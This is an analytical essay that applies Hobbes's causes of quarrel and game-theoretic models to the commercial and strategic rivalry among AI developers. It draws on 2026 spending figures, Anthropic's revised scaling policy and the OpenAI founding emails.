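# Competition, diffidence and glory in the rivalry over AI

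## What Hobbes meant by competition, diffidence and glory

Thomas Hobbes was a seventeenth-century English philosopher who lived through a civil war and argued for absolute government as the best security against another. He based his case on a thought experiment about how people would treat one another if no power could keep them in awe. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that they would live in a war of every man against every man. He finds "three principal causes of quarrel" in human nature, which he calls competition, diffidence and glory.

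The same words can sort explanations of the current rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI). A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, may press ahead because it wants what the winner will get, because it fears what a rival would do with the same technology, or because its leaders want the world to see that they came first. A government can have any of these reasons too. Each reason can produce a race that looks much the same from outside, but what it would take for the party to stop may depend on the reason.

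### From equal ability to the demand for respect

Hobbes's own phrase in *Leviathan* for what commentators call the state of nature is "the natural condition of mankind", as Hoekstra (2007) notes in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*. The chapter describing it is part of the book's account of human beings.

Hobbes starts from equality. People differ in strength, but the weakest can kill the strongest, by a plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, and his half-serious proof is that every man is content with his own share of wisdom. Rough equality is enough for his argument. Class notes in Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2019* (2019) treat it as a threshold, met when everyone is capable enough to have some hope of getting what he needs by killing. If some people were invincible, the others would see that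 fighting was hopeless and would not try.

Hobbes argues that people of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want a thing that they can neither divide nor use in common, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Mostly they are trying to stay alive, though sometimes they only want pleasure. Hobbes calls this kind of conflict competition, and its aim is gain. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, stresses that the argument does not depend on folly or a taste for violence.

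Eggers thinks such goods need to be scarce only in some places or at some times. Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, starts instead from Hobbes's account of power. On this reading, a person's power to keep what they have is sufficient only while it exceeds the power of others who want the same things. No fixed amount of power is therefore ever enough, and people would compete even if there were food for all. That argument applies more easily to companies and governments, which don't need food.

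Hobbes uses "diffidence" to mean distrust. The word now suggests shyness, but Pomona College's *The State of Nature*, a set of lecture notes, gives the older sense from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, a lack of confidence in someone or something. A man who plants a field and builds a house can expect others to join forces and take his crop, and perhaps his liberty or his life. Whoever drives him out then faces the same danger, so nobody trusts anybody. Hobbes writes that a distrustful man has no better way to keep himself safe than "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as he can, by force or by trickery, until he sees no power left that could endanger him.

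The Pomona College notes explain the reasoning with two people, You and Me, neither of whom wants to fight. You think I fear an attack from you, and we both know that surprise greatly improves the odds. You therefore have to consider that I may strike out of mistaken fear, and that you may have to strike first. I can reason the same way about you, even if neither of us wants anything the other has. The notes also raise a doubt about whether this mutual suspicion could start on its own, since people with nothing to gain from a fight would have little reason to expect one. On that view, competition comes first and diffidence grows out of it, which is also the order in which Hobbes presents them.

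Hobbes gives a further reason for distrust, which is that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they cannot survive for long by only defending themselves. The philosopher Gregory Kavka named the two kinds dominators and moderates. Eggers stresses that Hobbes begins the sentence about conquest with the word "also". On Eggers's reading, dominators make anticipation more urgent, but moderates would have had to anticipate even if there were no dominators.

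The last of the three, glory, is the pursuit of reputation. Hobbes thought every man expects his companions to value him as highly as he values himself. When they show contempt, he tries to force a higher valuation from them by hurting them, and from onlookers by the example. The slight can be as small as a word, a smile or a different opinion, and it can be aimed at his kindred, friends, nation, profession or name rather than at him. The idea can therefore also be applied to people who act on behalf of a company or a country.

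Glory can serve a person's safety as well as his vanity. Hobbes had written three chapters earlier that "Reputation of power, is power", because people who need protection gather round a man who has it. Someone whom others think weak invites attack. Piirimäe therefore distinguishes defensive glory, in which people refuse to let others undervalue them, from the reckless glory of those who delight in conquest and risk their lives for it. Eggers objects to classing people who seek to dominate as glory-seekers at all, because Hobbes describes glory as a reaction to contempt rather than an active wish to stand above others. He also thinks that glory aggravates conflicts which competition and diffidence have already started. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, give glory a larger role, because it motivates modest people as well as aggressive ones.

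The text supports Eggers on the order of the argument, because Hobbes reaches general anticipation before he mentions contempt. Outside Hobbes, though, it seems better to use "glory" for both the refusal to stand below a rival and the wish to stand above one, while remembering that one can occur without the other.

Hobbes defines war in this chapter as a known readiness to fight, lasting as long as there is no assurance to the contrary, even if no one is fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days. He applies the argument to states himself, saying that kings are always in "the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. He adds that this posture supports their subjects' industry and so does not bring the misery of the natural condition. The argument fits companies less well, because they live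 under governments that could in principle make all of them stop. His remark that people lock their doors and chests even where they know there are laws and armed officers is closer to their case.

### How to read a payoff table

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The smallest useful case has two parties with two moves each. In a rivalry over AI, suppose each party can either hold back, meaning it restrains its own effort, or press on. This gives four possible outcomes, which each party ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

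In the tables that follow, the rows are one party's moves and the columns are its rival's. Each cell holds two numbers, the row party's ranking of the outcome and then its rival's, and higher numbers are better. The numbers show only order, so 4 is not twice as good as 2. The row party's best move against a given column is the row with the highest first number, and the rival's best move against a given row is the column with the highest second number. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a cell in which neither party could do better by changing only its own move.

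In a prisoner's dilemma each party ranks the outcomes in this order: pressing on alone, both holding back, both pressing on, holding back alone.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Press on** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Pressing on yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival presses on. Since pressing on is better either way, both do it. The only equilibrium therefore gives them 2 each, although both would have preferred the outcome with 3 each. An agreement to hold back would fail without enforcement, because each party would gain by breaking it.

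An assurance game differs only at the top of the ranking. Each party likes mutual restraint best and pressing on alone second best.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Press on** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each party now does best by matching what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual pressing on are both equilibria. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If we treat the rankings as real amounts, we can calculate how much trust restraint requires. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and pressing on is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. Piirimäe thinks that amounts of 4, 3.5, 2 and 0.5 come closer to Hobbes, for whom trusting the wrong man is ruinous. With those numbers, restraint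 becomes the worse choice once the chance of meeting an aggressor exceeds 25%.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other to see who will swerve. Each player ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the last two swap places, so a collision is worse than being the only one to swerve.

| Chicken | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
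| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Press on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a game of chicken, the best reply to a rival who will certainly press on is to hold back. The game has two equilibria in which each side picks a single move, and in both, one side gives way and the other gets what it wanted. Each side therefore wants the other to think it is too stubborn to swerve, which is why some readers connect the game with glory.

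### One game for everything, or several

For decades commentators asked which of these games the state of nature is, and Schaefer and Sohn survey their answers. John Rawls called it the classical example of a prisoner's dilemma, and David Gauthier agreed, comparing it to international disarmament. Kavka preferred a prisoner's dilemma that the same people play repeatedly, so that reputation matters. Moehler (2009) makes the main case for a different single game in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*. On his account, most people in the state of nature are reasonable and would keep the peace if they could be sure that others would too.

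Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the assurance game fits Hobbes's text. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party attacks even when it knows that the other is peaceful, which Hobbes's moderates would not do. In an assurance game, nobody would do this, but his dominators would. In *Why We Can't All Just Get Along*, Dodds and Shoemaker (2002) therefore match the game to the type of person. Dominators act as if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and moderates as if they are in an assurance game. When a dominator meets a moderate, they are in what Dodds and Shoemaker call an assurance dilemma. The dominator attacks whatever the moderate does, so the moderate, whose first choice is peace, has to attack too.

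Eggers accepts this and takes it further. He argues that game theory is useful for particular decisions with particular outcomes, and that most commentators went wrong by treating the whole natural condition as one large game. He adds the original competition for goods that people need to survive, which he reads as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. He also acknowledges that the method is limited because Hobbes never gives the probabilities or the sizes of the stakes, and without them nobody can settle whether a moderate's decision to attack is rational in a given case.

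There is a more formal way to see that motive can change the game. Piirimäe borrows a formula from the political theorist Michael Taylor in which a party cares partly about its own payoff and partly about its lead over the rival:

utility = α × (own payoff − rival's payoff) + (1 − α) × own payoff

The weight α runs from 0, for a party that ignores its rival's payoff, to 1, for a party that cares only about the gap. If we again treat the rankings in the assurance game above as amounts and set α at 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 2 to each party, pressing on alone 2.5, both pressing on 1, and holding back alone −0.5. The game now has the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma. This change happens once α passes one third, or one seventh with the amounts Piirimäe prefers. He concedes that the numbers are conjectural. The direction of the effect is harder to dispute, because a large enough concern for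 being ahead makes a party press on against a rival it has no reason to fear.

Schaefer and Sohn run a similar exercise but start with money. There are three possible outcomes: if both people hold back, each gets $2; if only one does, that person gets nothing and the other gets $3; if neither does, each gets $1. Two people who care only about money are then in a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who sufficiently dislike inequality, whichever of them it favours, would rather both hold back. They can do so if each knows this about the other, but not knowing can stop them.

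Suppose the weight people give to equality is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 across a population, and nobody can see anyone else's weight. People with weights below one third, about 17% of the population, will always press on. Everyone can work this out, so they expect at most 83% to hold back. People with weights below 0.5 need better odds than that, so they press on too, which leaves at most 62.5% holding back. At those odds, even the person who cares most about equality prefers to press on. In the end nobody holds back, though most people wanted restraint and nobody enjoys domination. If people could see each other's preferences, both sides could safely hold back in about seven pairings out of ten. The collapse of restraint depends on everyone reasoning this far and knowing that the others do too, and some restraint can survive in a population that cares more about equality.

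The several-games view seems the better reading of Hobbes, and it makes the motives behind AI development worth investigating. If every rivalry without a common power were a prisoner's dilemma, it would hardly matter why a company or government was in the race, because it would press on unless someone could punish it for doing so. If fear produces an assurance game, two fearful governments might stop once each had good evidence, for instance from inspections, that the other had stopped. But a party that most wants to be the only one pressing on would treat the same evidence as a reason to continue.

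### Three questions that separate the motives

A party's conduct alone often doesn't show which game it is in. Eggers points out that under general distrust, moderates end up attacking as if they were dominators. The two differ in what they would do if circumstances changed, and three questions can help to show the difference. Would the party still press on if it knew that its rival would hold back? Would it press on if the parties shared the gains in fixed proportions, whoever got there first? Would it press on if its success had to stay secret? These questions are inferred from the payoffs, and Hobbes proposed no such tests.

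| Motive | Aim | Rival certain to hold back | Gains shared in fixed proportions | Success must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Gain | Presses on | Has no reason to race | Presses on |
| Diffidence | Safety | Holds back | Presses on | Presses on |
| Glory | Reputation | Presses on if it wants to be ahead; holds back if it only refuses to be behind | Presses on | Holds back |

The answers apply to a party with only one motive. Real parties probably have several, so a mixed answer doesn't indicate a mistake.

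A party that acts from fear has no reason for anticipation if it knows that its rivals will hold back, provided that the knowledge covers every rival it fears and lasts long enough to rely on. A developer that trusts one competitor but fears another still has a reason. A party that seeks gain also still has a reason to act, because it wants the prize even if nobody else is pursuing it. On Eggers's account, even Hobbes's moderates will take something they want when they can have it without a fight.

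Fixing each party's share of the profits weakens the motive of gain, because moving faster no longer brings a larger share. A party may still want the total to grow, but it does not need to be first. Its fear remains, because a rival who has agreed to divide the profits may still hold a dangerous technology. An agreement that also divided control of the technology might ease that fear. Glory persists only if standing comes from being first. If a party measured its standing by the size of its gains, as in Taylor's formula, equal shares would fix its lead at zero.

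Secrecy interferes most with the pursuit of glory, since people can't admire an achievement they haven't heard of. In practice, it can also interfere with the pursuit of gain and safety. A company has to tell customers about a product before they will pay for it, and a government that wants to deter its rivals needs them to know what it has. Hobbes remarked that reputation of power is power, so it can be unclear whether a state that insists on publicity wants admiration or wants to deter its enemies.

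## Companies competing for customers, computing power and staff

Competition for gain should be easiest to find among companies, since they exist largely to make money and publish accounts of how they spend it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build many of the data centres that AI models run in. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending (money for lasting assets such as buildings and chips) at over $210 billion for July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion that seemed likely in January. The yearly totals are forecasts, and some of the money goes to things other than AI.

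Amazon, Google and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. The big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing these results, but they hardly changed their spending plans. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that spending would rise again in 2027 and that he saw a "clear line of sight to attractive financial returns", according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026).

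Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The 2025 figure is more reliable, because a US prospectus must include audited annual accounts but may give unaudited figures for part of a year. The company also reported a nine-month net loss of $104 billion, mostly because it had issued notes that convert into its shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose with the share value. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was only $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year before, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

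Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. That is about 27 times its revenue for those nine months. It can meet these commitments only if its sales keep growing quickly or investors keep providing money.

Sales depend on having good models, and no company has kept the best ones for long. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by a little under half in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly attributes the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Users disliked several Claude releases, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. One quarter is thin evidence, and summer may be a slow season. But if thezvi is right, a company's sales growth can slow almost at once when its models fall behind for a few months.

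### How much rivals spend on a prize

Economists model this kind of rivalry as a contest, in which each party spends effort on a prize and improves its chances by spending more than the others. The standard version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) traces it to his papers of 1967 and 1974 and to the study of rent-seeking, which is the effort people put into winning favours such as a monopoly from a government. In Tullock's contest, a company that accounts for 30% of all the spending has a 30% chance of the prize. Its payoff, as in the general form that *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) gives for a single battle, is the chance of winning times the value of winning, minus the effort:

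expected payoff = V × (own spending ÷ total spending) − own spending

Here V is the value of the prize. An extra dollar of spending raises a company's expected winnings by V × (rivals' spending) ÷ (total spending)². The company should keep spending until that gain has fallen to one dollar. If *n* equal rivals each spend *x*, the rivals of any one company spend (*n* − 1)*x* and everyone together spends *nx*. The condition then becomes V(*n* − 1) ÷ (*n*²*x*) = 1, so each company spends

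*x* = (*n* − 1)V ÷ *n*²

With a prize worth 100, this gives the following amounts.

| Number of rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each wins on average | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 1 |

Each company spends less as more rivals enter, but total spending rises and uses up more of the prize. Economists call this rent dissipation. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) points out that in Tullock's version of the contest, the dissipated share doesn't depend on the size of the prize. If the market for AI were ten times larger, five equal rivals would still spend 80% of its value competing for it.

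Tullock's version assumes that each unit of effort costs the same as the last. This is doubtful for AI, because a company that wants twice as many chips quickly will probably pay more for each. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) uses rising costs, and in its formula a doubled prize increases each party's effort by only about 41%, while the cost of that effort still doubles. Some of the money in a contest over scarce inputs therefore goes to the sellers without improving anyone's chances of winning.

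Suppose two companies competing for a prize of 100 trust each other completely and spend only 1 each. Each has an even chance of winning and nets 49 on average. If one raises its spending to 9, it wins nine times out of ten and nets an average of 81, while its rival nets 9. The rival then does best by spending 21. The first company's best response is to raise its spending to nearly 25, and after another round or so both spend the 25 shown in the table.

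If we allow only two moves, spending 1 (hold back) and spending 25 (press on), the payoffs have the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma.

| Contest with two moves | Rival spends 1 | Rival spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Spend 1** | 49, 49 | 3, 71 |
| **Spend 25** | 71, 3 | 25, 25 |

Inspections, which can be enough in an assurance game, wouldn't help here, because each company would want to spend more even if it knew the other was spending 1.

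In the full contest, unlike the two-move version, the best amount to spend depends on what the rival spends. Against a rival that spends 64, a company does best to cut back to 16. A very rich company could therefore push a competitor to cut back by committing to a huge budget, but with two equal rivals this would not pay. The big spender would win 80% of the time and net 16, when it could have had 25. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that going first does bring an advantage once there are more than two rivals, and that a few parties who move one after another can together spend nearly the full value of the prize. The AI companies look more like this case, since they announce their budgets well ahead, where rivals can read them.

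### Shared markets and fixed shares

A company that is indifferent to risk has the same incentive to spend in a contest for one prize as in a market where several companies make money at once. If it does 30% of the spending, it can expect 30 on average, whether it has a 30% chance of winning 100 or a certain 30% share of 100.

Making part of the prize independent of effort makes more difference. Suppose two rivals agree in advance to split 40 of the 100 equally. They now compete for the other 60, so each spends 15 instead of 25. Each nets 35, which is the guaranteed 20 plus an average of 30 from the contest, minus the 15 spent. If they agreed on how to split the whole prize, neither would have any reason to spend on winning it.

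Companies can't agree to do this, because competition law forbids rivals to divide up a market. A government could get a similar effect with a tax. If it took 40% of the prize and didn't let companies deduct their spending, they would again be competing for the remaining 60%.

### Whether one company's gain is another's loss

Eggers's reading of Hobbes is harsher than the contest model. Eggers distinguishes goods that people only want from goods that they need to survive. When two people need the same indivisible good to live, giving it up means certain death, so for Hobbes neither can choose to. They fight, and one lives while the other dies. Eggers treats this as a zero-sum game in which mutual restraint is impossible, because both would die if they both gave up the good.

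For goods that people want but do not need, Eggers again takes restraint into account. Two dominators, who enjoy prevailing over others, face a prisoner's dilemma. Two moderates face a game of chicken, since each would take the good if unopposed but would rather lose it than fight for it.

The contest model is closer to these milder cases. The prize is fixed, even if neither company spends anything, so a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. But the companies have a common interest in spending less, because their combined net payoff is 98 if both spend 1 and only 50 if both spend 25.

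The market for AI is even further from zero-sum, because it has been growing. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of the same period in 2025. Amazon Web Services, the cloud business that sells Amazon's computing power and AI, increased its sales by 39% in the third quarter, to $46 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. Two sellers can't both grow like this by taking customers only from each other. Some established businesses may lose, including search advertising at Google, which is itself competing in AI. Google's managers concede that its AI answers and its Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links do, according to Finance.ua.

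Even with growth, each company still wants a larger share of the total, and it gets one by spending more than its rivals. A developer might also come to believe that it needs the lead to survive. Thezvi reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. If that were true, the next generation of models would be something like Eggers's vital good for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments, but not for Amazon or Microsoft, which could lose this race and go on selling other things.

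The comparison is also limited because even a company losing a fight for commercial survival has less reason to be desperate than Hobbes's man without food. When a company fails, its staff find other jobs and its creditors sell what is left.

### Which inputs are truly scarce

Economists call a good rivalrous if one party's use of it keeps others from using it. Chips are rivalrous because a chip that is training one company's model can't train another's at the same time. Supply grows from year to year, but nobody can increase it by next month, and Microsoft's late deliveries suggest that even the richest buyers have to wait.

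Yet rivals also sell each other computing power. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power from SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models, under contracts that run into 2029. It expects the fees to reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is more than half of what Anthropic took in per month during the third quarter. Anthropic has also promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. Hobbes's rivals would have fought over the chips, but SpaceXAI and Anthropic could agree on a price because courts enforce contracts. SpaceXAI now also makes money when Anthropic has enough demand to use those machines.

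Electricity used by one company is likewise unavailable to others, but the scarcity is more local. Data centres on the same grid compete for power, and a company that finds too little in one region can build in another. New power plants and lines generally take longer to build than chips take to make, so the power shortage may outlast the chip shortage.

Senior researchers are probably the scarcest input in the short run. A person can hold only one full-time job, and higher pay moves experienced people between companies without quickly producing many more of them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the possible loss of key staff among its risks. Researchers who change employers also bring a good understanding of how their old company trains its models, though the old company keeps that knowledge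 too. A company can therefore narrow a rival's lead by hiring its researchers, even when this doesn't slow the rival down.

A business can buy from several developers, so customers are not rivalrous in the strict sense. Cyprus Mail reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. Those companies were also free to buy from OpenAI.

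### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Rivalry also affected what a developer was willing to promise about safety. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

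Anthropic gave it up in Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals, grades its own progress on them, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the policy as still providing for delay, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the policy still had an appendix of commitments about competitors.

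In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives reasons that have little to do with customers. One is that nobody can reliably tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that it is high either. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models come out before such trials finish. Another reason is that the political climate had turned against regulation. The company also doubts that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

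Anthropic was blunter about competition elsewhere. In the policy itself, it argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage, and also quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told TIME that it didn't make sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

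Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, blames the companies for the pressure they complain about. He told Axios that they had spent years holding up regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. He thinks they all "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic is the most striking case because it talked the most about safety.

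The contest model supports half of Tegmark's argument. A company gains little by promising to hold back if its rivals haven't made the same promise, while a law that binds all of them removes the temptation to press ahead. It is much less clear whether Anthropic could have obtained such a law by asking for it. The old policy also had some merit. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. But rivals copied the promise when it was fairly easy to keep, and Anthropic withdrew the most demanding part before having to carry it out.

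### Gain or fear

Kaplan's remark fits either motive. A company could refuse to pause because it wants revenue and would lose customers to its competitors, or because it fears what careless developers might do if they took the lead. The policy gives only the second reason, but a company that cared solely about revenue would also have a strong incentive to give that reason.

A company that only wanted money might also promise to slow down when it was ahead, so the clause about a significant lead is weaker evidence of fear than it first appears. In the contest, the best reply to a rival that spends 1 is to spend 9, well below the 25 that each of two equal rivals spends. A company far in front can therefore save money by easing off, and the promise would cost it less than it seems.

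Better evidence comes from a case where Anthropic turned down business. Around the time of the revision, it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Simple pursuit of gain predicts OpenAI's deal very well but doesn't predict Anthropic's refusal. The refusal did bring some commercial benefit, since Claude went to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

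Gain is enough to explain the large cloud companies' spending. Jassy defends Amazon's budget by its expected returns and needs no theory about dangerous rivals. Anthropic's motives are more mixed, but it has had less and less room to act on fear. It signed the Amazon and SpaceXAI contracts after February, so they can't explain the policy revision, but they make any long pause far more expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when the company's shares began trading in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". As thezvi reads it, the prospectus is more guarded, and Anthropic would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. Even if fear is why Anthropic's founders wanted to be in the market,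 gain seems to better explain how the company has to behave from quarter to quarter, because a developer that pays for its computing power out of sales has to win customers.

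## The founding of OpenAI: fear of who would build AGI first

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's own founders had said they entered the field because they feared the wrong party would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the others in 2024, and the case made years of private correspondence public. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* collects these messages, along with others that OpenAI published in its defence.

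### The emails of 2015 and 2016

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and pay its researchers as a start-up would.

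This is close to what Hobbes called anticipation. Altman assumed that somebody would go ahead and wanted it to be somebody he trusted. He didn't accuse Google of anything or consider asking it to stop. A month later he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz should decide how to use the technology where the right use wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015. That morning Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would try to kill OpenAI by making everyone there a huge counteroffer. Greg Brockman, another founder, later wrote that OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked each for a personal promise to ignore other offers.

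Musk's fear seems to have grown once OpenAI existed. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had guessed a few days earlier that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. That may be sensible for one company, but if every company does it, they will all fear each other more than the facts justify.

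### The quarrel over control in 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more computing power than a nonprofit could easily pay for. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. He wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" through exclusive access to a start-up's chips, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published. Musk also sent round an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, an early sign of the fear that later appeared between states.

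When OpenAI's founders discussed turning it into a company, Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares, the post of chief executive and enough board seats to control the company at first. He expected his control to shrink quickly, to about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was a guarantee that no single person would end up with absolute control of AGI.

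On September 20 the two men sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and said they feared it too. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

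Their argument matters to the view that fear drove OpenAI's founding because it doesn't depend on Google's character. They argued that anyone who controlled AGI alone would be dangerous, including a friend who had paid for the laboratory. People who believe this can't make themselves safe just by building AGI first, because they then have to worry about which of them controls it.

### What the lawsuit settled

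Musk left the board in February 2018. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business behind his back. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of a restructuring that OpenAI completed in 2025.

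On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Because of the legal deadlines, Musk could sue only over harm suffered after a date between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). He said he hadn't understood until 2023 how far OpenAI had changed.

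The verdict was a finding about dates, so it did not support what either side said about it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said it confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk said the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, and promised to appeal.

The documents are more useful than the verdict, but both sides quote them selectively. Musk's lawyers quoted Musk as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the full call notes, which OpenAI printed in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he immediately adds that it should be a "B-corp or C-corp or something", both of which are kinds of company. OpenAI chose which pages of Brockman's private journal to print in reply. The emails from the time deserve more weight than either side's commentary, though the people writing them were often trying to persuade each other.

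### How much doubt restraint can survive

If the founders were only afraid, they should have been in something like an assurance game, in which each side likes mutual restraint best. This table shows Piirimäe's payoffs for Hobbes's version.

| Assurance game with Piirimäe's amounts | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0.5, 3.5 |
| **Press on** | 3.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

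If *q* is the chance that the rival presses on, holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q* on average, or 4 − 3.5*q*. Pressing on is worth 3.5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* on average, or 3.5 − 1.5*q*. The two are equal when 2*q* = 0.5, so pressing on is the better choice once *q* exceeds 25%.

The threshold is low because a party loses 1.5 by trusting an aggressor but only 0.5 by pressing on against a peaceful rival. If defeat were worth −10 instead of 0.5, a party would lose 12 by trusting an aggressor, and the threshold would fall to 4%. Someone who expects the loser to live under a dictatorship can therefore find a very small doubt unbearable, even if they sincerely want peace.

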